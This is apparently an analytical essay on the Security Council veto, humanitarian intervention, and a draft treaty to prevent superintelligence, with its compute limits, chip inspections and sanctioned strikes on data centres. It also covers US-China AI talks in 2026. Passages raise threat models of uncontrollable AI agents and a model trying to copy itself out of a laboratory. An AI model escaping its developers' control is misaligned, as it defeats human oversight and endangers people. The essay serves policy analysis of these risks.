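In 2005 UN members tried to settle the argument with the "responsibility to protect". They accepted that each government must protect its people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. If a government manifestly failed to do so, other states could act together, using force as a last resort. The Security Council had to approve any use of force, and its permanent members kept their vetoes. In a chapter of Murray's *System, Society and the World* (2015), Tim Dunne calls this a strong concession to pluralism. The permanent members agreed to the responsibility to protect only on the understanding that it gave them no new obligations.

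The Council first used the idea to authorise war against a functioning government in March 2011. Muammar Gaddafi's army was advancing on rebel-held Benghazi, and the Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone. The Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out an occupation. Ten members voted in favour and none against, while Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstained.

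NATO aircraft stopped the advance and then kept bombing for seven months, until rebels captured and killed Gaddafi. Russia and China said that NATO had turned a mandate to protect civilians into one for regime change, while some of its members armed one side of a civil war. South Africa, which had voted for the resolution, made much the same complaint. NATO governments replied that civilians would not be safe while Gaddafi's army could still attack them.

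The wording of the mandate made this dispute more likely. In 1991 everyone could see when Iraq had left Kuwait and the operation had achieved its aim, but nobody can observe in the same way when civilians are safe. A government that abstains on such a mandate has to trust those who carry it out, and Russia and China had less reason to do so after the intervention in Libya. Later in 2011 Brazil proposed that the Council monitor more closely how states use its authorization, but the permanent members never adopted this as a rule.

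In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that condemned Syria's violent treatment of protesters and hinted at sanctions but did not authorise force. The Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said that the Council could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. China said that threats of sanctions would not help and that the Council should respect Syria's sovereignty. The two countries vetoed further drafts in February and July 2012.

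Dunne doubts that Libya made the difference, and writes that "Syria would have been Syria without Libya". Russia had a naval base in Syria and an old ally to protect, and outside powers had good reason to fear a war there. He is probably right about Russia, although Libya gave Russia and China a respectable argument for their vetoes. The other votes suggest that Libya had a real but shorter effect on states with less at stake. Brazil, India and South Africa abstained on a draft resolution on Syria in October 2011. By February 2012 the killing was much worse, and India and South Africa voted for a draft that included no threat of force. Thirteen members voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed it.

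Bellamy objects more broadly that pluralists and solidarists both treat an intervention as a single event, and pay too little attention to preventing the crisis and to rebuilding afterwards. This criticism applies to Libya too. The states that bombed it did little to rebuild it, and by 2014 it was in another civil war.

Williams (2016) argues in *Pluralism, the English School and the Challenge of Normative Theory* that resistance from Russia, China and India since the 1990s has made pluralism more useful for explaining how states behave. However, he still finds Jackson's version too narrow.

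### Korea and the missing Soviet delegate

In 1950 the Council came close to authorising force against a state backed by a permanent member, which it could not do over Syria. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June with Stalin's approval. The Soviet delegate had been boycotting the Council since January because the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held China's seat. In his absence the Council recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the attack, and then asked the United States to command their forces under the UN flag. Moscow called these decisions void because a permanent member had not concurred. Its delegate returned on 1 August, after which the Council could do nothing more against North Korea.

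The UN force saved South Korea. But in October, with the General Assembly's approval, it crossed the old border to reunite the country and advanced towards China. The government in Beijing, which had no seat at the UN, sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Soviet pilots fought American ones, which both governments kept secret. The fighting ended in July 1953 close to where it had begun, after more than two million deaths.

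The Korean War shows that states can enforce a rule of coexistence over a great power's objection, and how dangerous doing so is. The war might have ended in the autumn of 1950 if the UN force had stopped at the old border, as Bush's coalition stopped in 1991. China entered in strength only when its own frontier seemed at risk.

The Soviet Union never repeated its mistake of staying away from the Security Council. In November 1950 the United States persuaded the General Assembly to adopt a procedure that lets it recommend collective measures, including force, when a veto blocks the Council. NATO chose not to use this procedure over Kosovo.

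### Ukraine, where the aggressor held the veto

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. It claimed self-defence on behalf of two breakaway regions it had just recognised, and accused Ukraine of genocide there. The next day, eleven members of the UN Security Council voted for a draft resolution that deplored the aggression and demanded a withdrawal. Russia, which was chairing the Council that month, vetoed it. China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. China said it respected every country's territorial integrity but that Russia had legitimate security concerns about NATO's expansion. It also opposed sanctions that the Council had not approved.

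The matter then went to the General Assembly, where 141 states voted to condemn the invasion, five voted against and 35 abstained. States agreed about as widely on who had broken the law as they had over Kuwait, and the rule was the same. But no coalition came to drive Russia out. President Joe Biden refused to send American troops to fight or to impose a no-fly zone, because a direct clash between NATO and Russia would have been a third world war.

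Western governments and some of their Asian allies instead armed Ukraine, froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves and restricted trade. This was a kind of joint enforcement, and it went well beyond what the old law of neutrality allowed. Meanwhile, China and India bought more Russian oil, and Russia kept fighting. Unity among the enforcing governments also depended on who led them. In February 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, the Council passed an American resolution that called for an end to the war without identifying who had started it. The United States and Russia voted for it, while Britain and France abstained.

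| Case | What the Council did about force | Permanent members not in favour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | Recommended it | Soviet Union (absent) | War with China, then an armistice |
| Kuwait, 1990 | Authorised it | China (abstained) | Iraq expelled |
| Haiti, 1994 | Authorised it | China (abstained) | Military rulers gave way as American forces approached |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Did not authorise it | Russia, China | NATO bombed anyway |
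| Iraq, 2003 | Passed no new authorisation | France, Russia, China | The United States and its allies invaded |
| Libya, 2011 | Authorised it | Russia, China (both abstained) | Government overthrown |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Could not even condemn the invasion | Russia (vetoed), China (abstained) | Arms and sanctions, but no rescuing army |

With all five permanent members present, the Council has authorised joint force only against weaker states, and only when no permanent member thought a vital interest was at stake. It has never authorised force against a permanent member. Even in the successful cases, the United States or a few of its allies supplied most of the force, so the Council was mainly giving them permission.

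A state's use of a veto does not prove that its interest was vital. Measured by treaties, arms sales and personnel, Moscow had more at stake in Iraq in 1990 than in Yugoslavia in 1999, yet it gave way only in the first case, largely because in 1990 it hoped for so much from the West. A great power's willingness to let others punish its friends seems to depend at least as much on its relations with the enforcers as on its ties to the friend. Rwanda also shows that even when no vital interest stands in the way, somebody must still want to act.

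### What the veto is for

Defenders of the veto think that not every use of it is a failure. The UN's founders did not expect to enforce the law against one another. They gave the great powers a veto partly so that nobody could legally oblige members to fight one of those powers, and partly because neither Washington nor Moscow would have joined without it.

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, shows what they wanted to avoid. In December 1939 it expelled the Soviet Union for invading Finland and urged its members to help the Finns. Britain and France, already at war with Germany, planned to send troops, but Finland made peace before they could set out. Although the League had judged the case correctly, acting on its judgement might have left Britain and France fighting Hitler and Stalin at the same time.

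Ukraine fits this defence of the veto only in part. A war between NATO and Russia would have been far worse than the war that took place, so it was sensible not to enforce the law by force. But nuclear weapons deterred NATO, and would have done so even if Russia had held no veto. As Lippmann and Wallace said of the Baruch Plan, a voting rule has little effect on whether great powers fight. The veto did keep Russia in the United Nations and deny its opponents the legal standing of a police force.

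Great powers sometimes yield to pressure. In 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt to retake the Suez Canal and vetoed calls in the Security Council for a ceasefire. The General Assembly then demanded that they stop. They withdrew within weeks, chiefly because the United States refused to support the pound while they stayed. No outside power used force to make these two permanent members withdraw, but the pressure came from an ally on which they depended, and no country had similar leverage over Russia in 2022.

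The defence is weakest where a permanent member uses its veto to shield someone else. Neither a Council statement condemning Syria in 2011 nor a thirty-day extension in 2017 for the investigators of its gas attacks would have started a war between great powers. France has proposed that the permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity, except where their own vital interests are at stake. This exception would let each member decide which of its interests are vital. Britain has accepted a similar code of conduct, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either scheme.

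## A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

The Security Council cannot act against its permanent members, which include the two countries that lead in AI, the United States and China. A treaty against superintelligence would therefore need another way to deal with a violation by either country. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, propose one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute's leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction.

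Like the Baruch Plan, the draft treaty combines a common purpose with limits on the strongest states and a right to punish violators. Unlike that plan, it would let any member use force against a forbidden AI project without first asking the Security Council or anyone else.

### What members would give up

The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join the coalition, because the two countries could offer members security and access to AI for permitted uses, and could sanction states that stayed out.

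Members would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone build it on their territory. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft limits things that are easier to measure. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

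The main limit applies to training, in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Engineers measure the scale of training in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Training run | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Up to 10²² | No oversight |
| Medium | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Large | Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
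| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban would have covered many models that existed when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, but governments and companies would give up building more capable general ones. The authors accept that the United States would lose its lead.

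Before a medium training run, a government would have to show the coalition's technical staff all the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, would then have to approve the run in writing. A French company training a mid-sized model would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments, unless its work fell under an exemption such as the one for medical technology. The United States and China would also each gain a veto over much of the other's AI industry.

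Members would also have to say where their chips are. The draft measures computing capacity against the H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Within 120 days, any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility its government had declared. Each government would submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical staff's approval. Private owners could keep their chips, but armed forces and intelligence agencies would lose much of the secrecy around their computing capacity.

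Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because few companies make the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, and the Executive Council could cap the number of chips that members produce. China claims Taiwan and would not accept it as a party to a treaty. The draft therefore borrows a solution from nuclear safeguards, under which inspectors visit Taiwan's reactors through a three-way arrangement with the United States.

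The most unusual sacrifice would be freedom of research. Members would have to stop work that significantly advances general AI towards superintelligence, makes training much more efficient, or improves AI chips. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this restriction but think the other limits would soon fail without it. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that pace, the same capability would take 1/27 of the computing, so a single chip could do the work of the 16 that the draft leaves unmonitored.

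Governments would have to punish researchers who broke the rule and stop others from funding, publishing or teaching the forbidden work. Since 1946, US law has required nuclear weapons designs to be kept secret, even those produced by private citizens, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech. A ban on machine-learning methods would affect far more people than the secrecy law.

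### What inspectors would check

At a declared data centre, inspectors would compare the chips with the register and use tamper-proof cameras to watch the site between visits. They would measure the chips' electricity use, the heat they give off and the traffic between them. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so the technical staff could also require connections that are too slow for training but fast enough to run finished models.

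The operator would also declare what the chips had been doing. Inspectors could then rerun some of the declared jobs and see whether the results matched. If they still could not be confident, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

Nuclear safeguards already use some of these methods. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place. But AI inspectors would work inside the data centres, while the American inspectors at Votkinsk stayed outside the missile factory. They would have to do so for some years, because chips that can reliably report their own use probably need another two to five years of development. In a June 2025 report on verifying AI agreements, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart found that many of the ideal technical tools do not yet exist but that physical access can often replace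 them. Governments that want an agreement soon would therefore have to admit more foreign inspectors than if they waited, but if they waited there would be more chips to find.

Military and intelligence data centres would get fewer foreign visits and more automatic monitoring than other sites, though the draft leaves the details open. The US Congress would probably want at least as much protection for the National Security Agency's computers as it gave to chemical plants.

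Checking the research ban depends more on people. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects, track where they were employed and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to follow many of them. Members would also have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to the Americans would have rights against her own government under the treaty, and punishing her would violate it. Individuals could hold such rights in Grotius's wider community of humankind, but not under Oppenheim's law between states.

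Scher and colleagues admit that these checks could miss a few people with a new idea. They also assume that existing models are fairly safe to run. In August 2025 they did not think such models could do much to help create superintelligence. If a model can do a large part of AI research by itself, inspectors would have to know what it is working on as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues warn that this would be harder and might be impossible, which is one of their main reasons for wanting an agreement early.

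### Who decides that a member has cheated

A member that suspected another of a violation could demand an explanation, which would be due within five days. It could then ask for a challenge inspection, and the accused would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the violator surrender hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

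The Executive Council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil or any finding against itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter because no single member can block an inspection. The United States and China would each still have their own intelligence services and inspectors in the other's declared data centres, but neither could get an official finding against the other.

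Under the draft treaty, any member with "credible evidence" that someone was building superintelligence, or was about to, could take Protective Actions on its own, including the use of force. It should first try trade restrictions, asset and visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, but it could skip these steps in an emergency. It would have to publish its reasons, keep the action proportionate, take no territory, seek no regime change and stop once the danger was over. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards by consensus, so the United States or China could block any criticism of its own attack.

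Baruch wanted to abolish the veto over punishment. Scher and colleagues keep a veto over the verdict but not over punishment by individual members. The result is harsher for a small state, because two governments could convict it and either could attack it even if the other disagreed.

### How states would join and leave

Scher and colleagues wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to the treaty, so the draft comes with a hypothetical series of stages. In the first, the two presidents would issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. These would be rules of coexistence, and the more demanding parts would follow once each side trusted the other more. The American position has not moved far since then. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science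 adviser, told the Security Council that he rejected centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*.

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to move faster and not wait for another warning shot. When the heads of several AI companies called for the industry to pace its progress, Miotti replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slower development would still lead to superintelligence. He wants national bans first, then bilateral agreements, along with efforts to deter development everywhere else. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that follows part of this plan. It would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek a worldwide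 ban.

Governments would also want to know how a ban ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at eight earlier arrangements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none that set out conditions for ending the agreement altogether. The arrangements mainly dealt with states that wanted to leave early. A limit on AI needs clauses on both termination and withdrawal because it postpones large economic benefits, and states will accept the delay more readily if they can see how the limit might rise.

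A good condition for relaxing the limit should track the real danger, be easy to verify, leave states enough freedom and have some precedent. Finke ranks the first of these highest and state freedom second. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify but unrelated to the danger, and companies could spend the waiting time preparing to race on the day the limit ends. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might disagree with it about which dangers matter or how much risk to accept. Finke also considers a list of technical problems that researchers must solve first, such as proving mathematically that a system will stay within certain bounds. He recommends combining several of these ideas. States would agree on a fixed period and, at its start, set up a new organisation to specify the conditions for safe development by the time the period ends. A state could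 withdraw sooner in extraordinary circumstances.

The MIRI draft has no end date. It suggests that members might lift the limits after researchers had spent years solving problems of AI control and had reached a consensus that their methods worked. The Executive Council would have to agree, so either leader could keep the limits in place by refusing, much as the United States and Britain kept the embargo on Iraq. A government that thought the danger had passed could then escape the limits only by leaving the treaty.

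The draft makes leaving very hard. A state would give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable every large chip cluster and all its advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still face attack afterwards. Finke proposes four months' notice and no surrender of chips. His figure assumes that an outsider has bought enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead.

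Finke mainly warns that a treaty which leaves states too little sovereignty makes them more likely to violate it. Under the draft, for example, an American president who lost faith in the treaty could follow the rules for leaving and give up the country's AI infrastructure, or break the treaty and keep the infrastructure. Nobody could take the chips by force from a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. For the two leading states, strict exit terms would therefore mostly penalize leaving by the rules.

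Easy exit is less dangerous if the two rivals are close. In the worked game between two states, cheating benefits a state only while its rival holds back. A state that leaves openly gives its rival notice, and the rival then races too, which removes the advantage of racing alone. This is a weaker deterrent for a country with a long lead. Finke assumes the United States is about seven months ahead of China, and a four-month notice period would let it resume the race with its lead intact.

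If a single superintelligence would kill everyone, easy exit defeats the treaty's purpose, because the race that follows is as fatal as cheating. The draft is based on that belief, and its terms are consistent with it. It would probably still be better if it accepted that the two leading states can leave and relied on inspectors to make sure that neither leaves in secret. The exit clause is more realistic against smaller states, though they might fairly ask why the terms should be enforceable only against them.

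### Who could lawfully bomb a data centre

Lawyers took up questions of this kind in the autumn of 2026. Koh and Walton (2026) responded to warnings from technology company leaders in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*. A month later, in *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* (*pacta sunt servanda* is Latin for "agreements must be kept"), Future of Citizenship asked how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. The UN Charter contains no rule about AI, so the answer depends on who uses force and on what grounds.

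The Security Council has the clearest authority. It decides for itself what threatens the peace, and it has defined such threats broadly before. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands, even if the state had not joined the treaties on those weapons. The Security Council could also declare a huge training run a threat to the peace and authorise states to stop it. Any permanent member could veto this, including Britain, France and Russia, none of which has a guaranteed seat on the draft's Executive Council.

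A coalition acting without the Security Council would have to rely on consent. States sometimes agree in advance that others may intervene on their territory. The African Union's founding treaty gives the organisation a right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In 1960 Britain, Greece and Turkey reserved a right to take action if anyone overturned the constitutional settlement of Cyprus. Turkey relied on that right when it invaded in 1974, and lawyers still disagree about whether it allowed the use of force.

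Advance consent of this kind might justify an attack on a member that had broken the AI treaty, but not on a country that had never joined, because a treaty does not bind outsiders. A state that has left can argue that it withdrew its consent when it left. The draft allows Protective Actions both against states that never joined and against those that have left. The Charter also prevails over other treaties when they conflict, so members cannot give one another general permission to use force that the Charter forbids.

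Scher and colleagues rely mainly on self-defence. They argue that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every state, and that the threat could develop so fast that states may have to defend themselves before they are attacked. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The United States, Britain and some others think it also covers an imminent attack, but many governments reject this or accept it only in very narrow cases. Training a model is not an armed attack, and the government responsible might intend no harm.

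Supporters of the draft could reply that an attack should count as imminent when the victim has one last chance to prevent it. American and British officials have argued for something close to this since the attacks of 11 September 2001. But with AI, nobody can say when that last chance is. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, which is why they set their limit so low. A low limit is sensible for a ban, but many projects above it would pose no immediate danger, and bombing one would be hard to defend as the last chance to prevent harm.

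The precedents don't help much either. The draft cites the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that powerful states take such action, but the Security Council authorized none of them, and it unanimously condemned Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor in 1981.

Milder measures have a firmer legal basis. Any state may refuse to sell chips, subject to its trade agreements. A state injured by a breach of a treaty may also respond with acts that would normally be unlawful, if they are proportionate and do not amount to force. Quietly interrupting a training run with malicious software might qualify. But such acts are lawful only against a state that has broken its own obligations, so again members would have a better legal case against each other than against outsiders. Politically, however,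 the most likely target is a weak outsider, and the least likely is a founding member with nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that states could deter one another without a treaty by threatening one another's AI projects. If one great power tried to use AI to dominate the rest, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and might eventually strike data centres. Expecting this, each government would hold back. The paper calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already largely describes the position of the leading powers, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to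 damage.

Such deterrence doesn't require solidarity, because the rivals don't have to share a purpose or agree on a law, and neither claims to be enforcing one. Each protects itself, and the result is a balance of power, which Bull counted among the institutions of international society. A government can also adopt the policy immediately and on its own, whereas a treaty takes years to negotiate.

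For the threat of sabotage to work, a state must notice the dangerous project in time, be able to stop it and persuade its rival not to hit back. It must also be right about which projects are dangerous. Suppose one rival project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and intelligence services recognise 90% of the real bids but raise a false alarm over 10% of the harmless projects. Only 32% of their alarms would be correct, so a state that acted on every alarm would usually attack a harmless project. If inspectors cut the rate of false alarms to 1%, 83% of the alarms would be correct. These figures are invented, but they show why sabotage deterrence benefits from inspection. Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommended more transparency, data centres far from cities and a clear understanding of how far each step might escalate.

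Deterrence is easier with nuclear weapons because a government can usually tell whether it has been attacked with one. A bid for dominance through AI could look much like ordinary commercial progress until quite late. Rivals might therefore strike early, when their evidence is weakest, for fear that they would be unable to strike later.

### Bull's objection

The MIRI draft requires several of the things Bull feared would follow if states treated force as law enforcement without agreeing on who had broken the law. Members may not take reprisals for a justified Protective Action or treat it as aggression, so the target, like a robber facing the police, may not shoot back. Members must also assist reasonable measures against outsiders, or at least not obstruct them, which leaves little room for neutrality.

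The treaty would also harm alliances. Suppose that China claimed to have found a forbidden project in Japan and bombed the data centre. The United States has been bound since 1960 to help defend Japan, but under the AI treaty it would have promised not to treat a justified strike as aggression. Only the Executive Council could decide whether the strike was justified, and it could not do so unless the United States and China agreed. If they disagreed, each could cite the treaty to argue that the other was in the wrong.

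The draft's defenders can fairly argue that a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations is far more precise than a ban on aggression, and that inspectors can check compliance. Protective Actions would also have a clearer end than the intervention in Libya, because inspectors can confirm that chips have been switched off or destroyed. But the draft also allows force against restricted research, and against a state that "imminently intends" to break the rules. Rival states could easily disagree about whether a paper on training methods advances superintelligence, or about what a government intends.

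Scher and colleagues also argue that states would use force against a rogue project with or without a treaty, so it is better to write down the conditions. This is partly right, since requiring states to publish their reasons and seize no territory is better than having no rules. But the public promise of force, which is meant to deter violations, may also make attacks look more respectable. A government that would have hesitated to break the UN Charter might feel freer to attack if a treaty approved by most of the world appeared to permit it.

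Others expect disagreement to disappear as leaders come to understand the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that building superintelligence would be suicide and that rulers of rogue states don't want to die either. A leader who failed to understand this would be surrounded by an alliance of powers that did. But force is needed only against a government that is not persuaded, and that government will see an unprovoked attack on its industry. The objection is therefore strongest in the cases for which the draft provides force.

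Advocates of a ban can also appeal to pluralists. Miotti argues that superintelligent systems could overpower governments and so destroy the sovereignty of every nation. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* makes a similar point, that international security rests on the assumption that humans control the most dangerous weapons. On this view a ban resembles the rule against annexing a neighbour, which rival states enforced together after Iraq seized Kuwait. This is a strong argument for the treaty's purpose, and a pluralist who accepted the evidence of danger ought to agree with it, but it is a weaker argument for enforcement. In 1990 the Iraqi army was already in Kuwait, whereas members of an AI treaty would have to act against a harm that had not happened and that the accused government did not expect.

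Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, accepts that any treaty will be vulnerable to cheating, because the gain could be enormous. He proposes a public agreement to punish any cheat by more than it gained. The worked game supports this, since a penalty that a cheat may escape has to exceed the gain to deter cheating. But other states may be unable to punish a country that has built a superintelligence and controls it. Manheim answers that the agreement would also set out what the future superintelligence ought to do to remedy the cheating. In that case, enforcement would depend, as a last resort, on the superintelligence that the ban was meant to prevent.

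Sabotage deterrence avoids part of Bull's objection because the states that practise it don't claim to be enforcing a law. Japan could still call on its ally, a neutral country could stay out, and the state under attack could defend itself without becoming a criminal. But that state could also feel justified in retaliating, and no agreed rule would tell either side where to stop. Hendrycks and his co-authors would reply that states will threaten one another's projects in any case, and that clear warnings make this safer. That is plausible for two cautious governments with good intelligence, but much less so in a crisis, when each suspects that the other is weeks from a decisive lead.

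Between the United States and China, the treaty would resemble the threat of sabotage, because under both, each government would judge the other for itself and could attack on its own evidence. The treaty would add a numerical limit, a register of chips and on-site inspectors, which would make a mistaken attack less likely. It would also add a promise not to retaliate, which neither government could be trusted to keep if the other bombed its territory. Negotiators could drop that promise, along with the two countries' licence to use force against each other, and the draft would still keep most of its usefulness between rivals.

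## What the United States, China and the United Nations agreed and refused in 2026

The draft treaty against superintelligence would begin with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese presidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, but made no such declaration. Their governments set up talks on AI and promised a channel for reporting incidents. According to the Americans, the two governments also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. But the United States refused rules written by international bodies, and China resisted calls to slow development.

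### One dialogue with two names

In May, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two governments would hold talks on AI. They had held such a meeting once before, in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

The September summit produced two more definite arrangements. The White House's account, carried in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), lists a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on communications in military crises.

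The White House added that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that three days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the talks "the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". The difference in terms is probably harmless for now, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. It would matter in a binding text, because an agreement on "super intelligence" in its usual sense would cover only systems that nobody has yet built.

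Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has been the most specific about the agenda. He suggested in September that the talks could produce protocols for responding to AI agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to private groups. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. In the same speech he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

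Exchanging testing practices would require each government to tell the other only how it looks for danger in a model, not what it found, and neither would have to hold back a model that failed. The exchange could still be useful, because two governments that measure danger in the same way are less likely to reach very different estimates of it. But a good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen also shows how to get that help out of the model, so both governments will probably keep their most useful tests secret. They may also use tests against each other. In 2025 the US government's AI testing centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describing them as insecure and behind American ones.

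### What would count as an incident

Neither government has explained what the incident channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

Governments have addressed this problem before, with nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing for two days, until monitors in Sweden detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. When an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety, the government must report details including the time, place, probable cause and likely path of the release. No one punishes a state that fails to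 report, but the convention makes clear what it should have reported.

Deciding which incidents to report would be harder under an equivalent for AI. An American agent breaking into a Chinese company's network would be a clear case, since the effects would already have crossed the border. But if a model tried to copy itself out of a laboratory in California and engineers stopped it, nothing would have reached China, and reporting the attempt would reveal a good deal to Beijing about how capable the model was. Criminals might also use a published Chinese model to attack an American hospital, and the Chinese government might then know less about the attack than the victim did.

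A channel also fails if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In 2022 China cancelled several sets of military talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives. Beijing has tended to treat such contacts as a favour it can withdraw when relations are bad, which is when they are most needed. The September promise on military crises may mean this is changing, but that won't be clear until a crisis occurs.

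### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip.

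He gave more than one version of it. In the first, people would take part in "any military decisions" involving AI, and AI would not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview he said only that no major operation should begin without human involvement. The first version would affect nearly every drone and air-defence battery in both armed forces. Under the second, a general could meet the requirement by ordering an attack, even if machines then chose every target.

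The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Xinhua report that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The quoted passage does not mention the military. The Chinese summary of the talks recorded a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, and the United States had not yet published its own summary when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. By contrast, both governments published the promise that Biden and Xi made in 2024 about nuclear launches. Bessent's version covers many more weapons, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

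Trump made the other announcement himself, telling reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Two months earlier he had been reluctant to add any guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. Since then a series of technology failures in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters from both parties had objected to the growth of data centres. Such pressures can move a president towards an agreement but can fade before his officials have written it.

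### American objections to global rules

On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump's announcement the next day is less at odds with his warning than it seems, because he objects to rules that many governments write together and an international body applies. Two presidents can agree on guardrails without giving anyone else a say, and either can drop them later.

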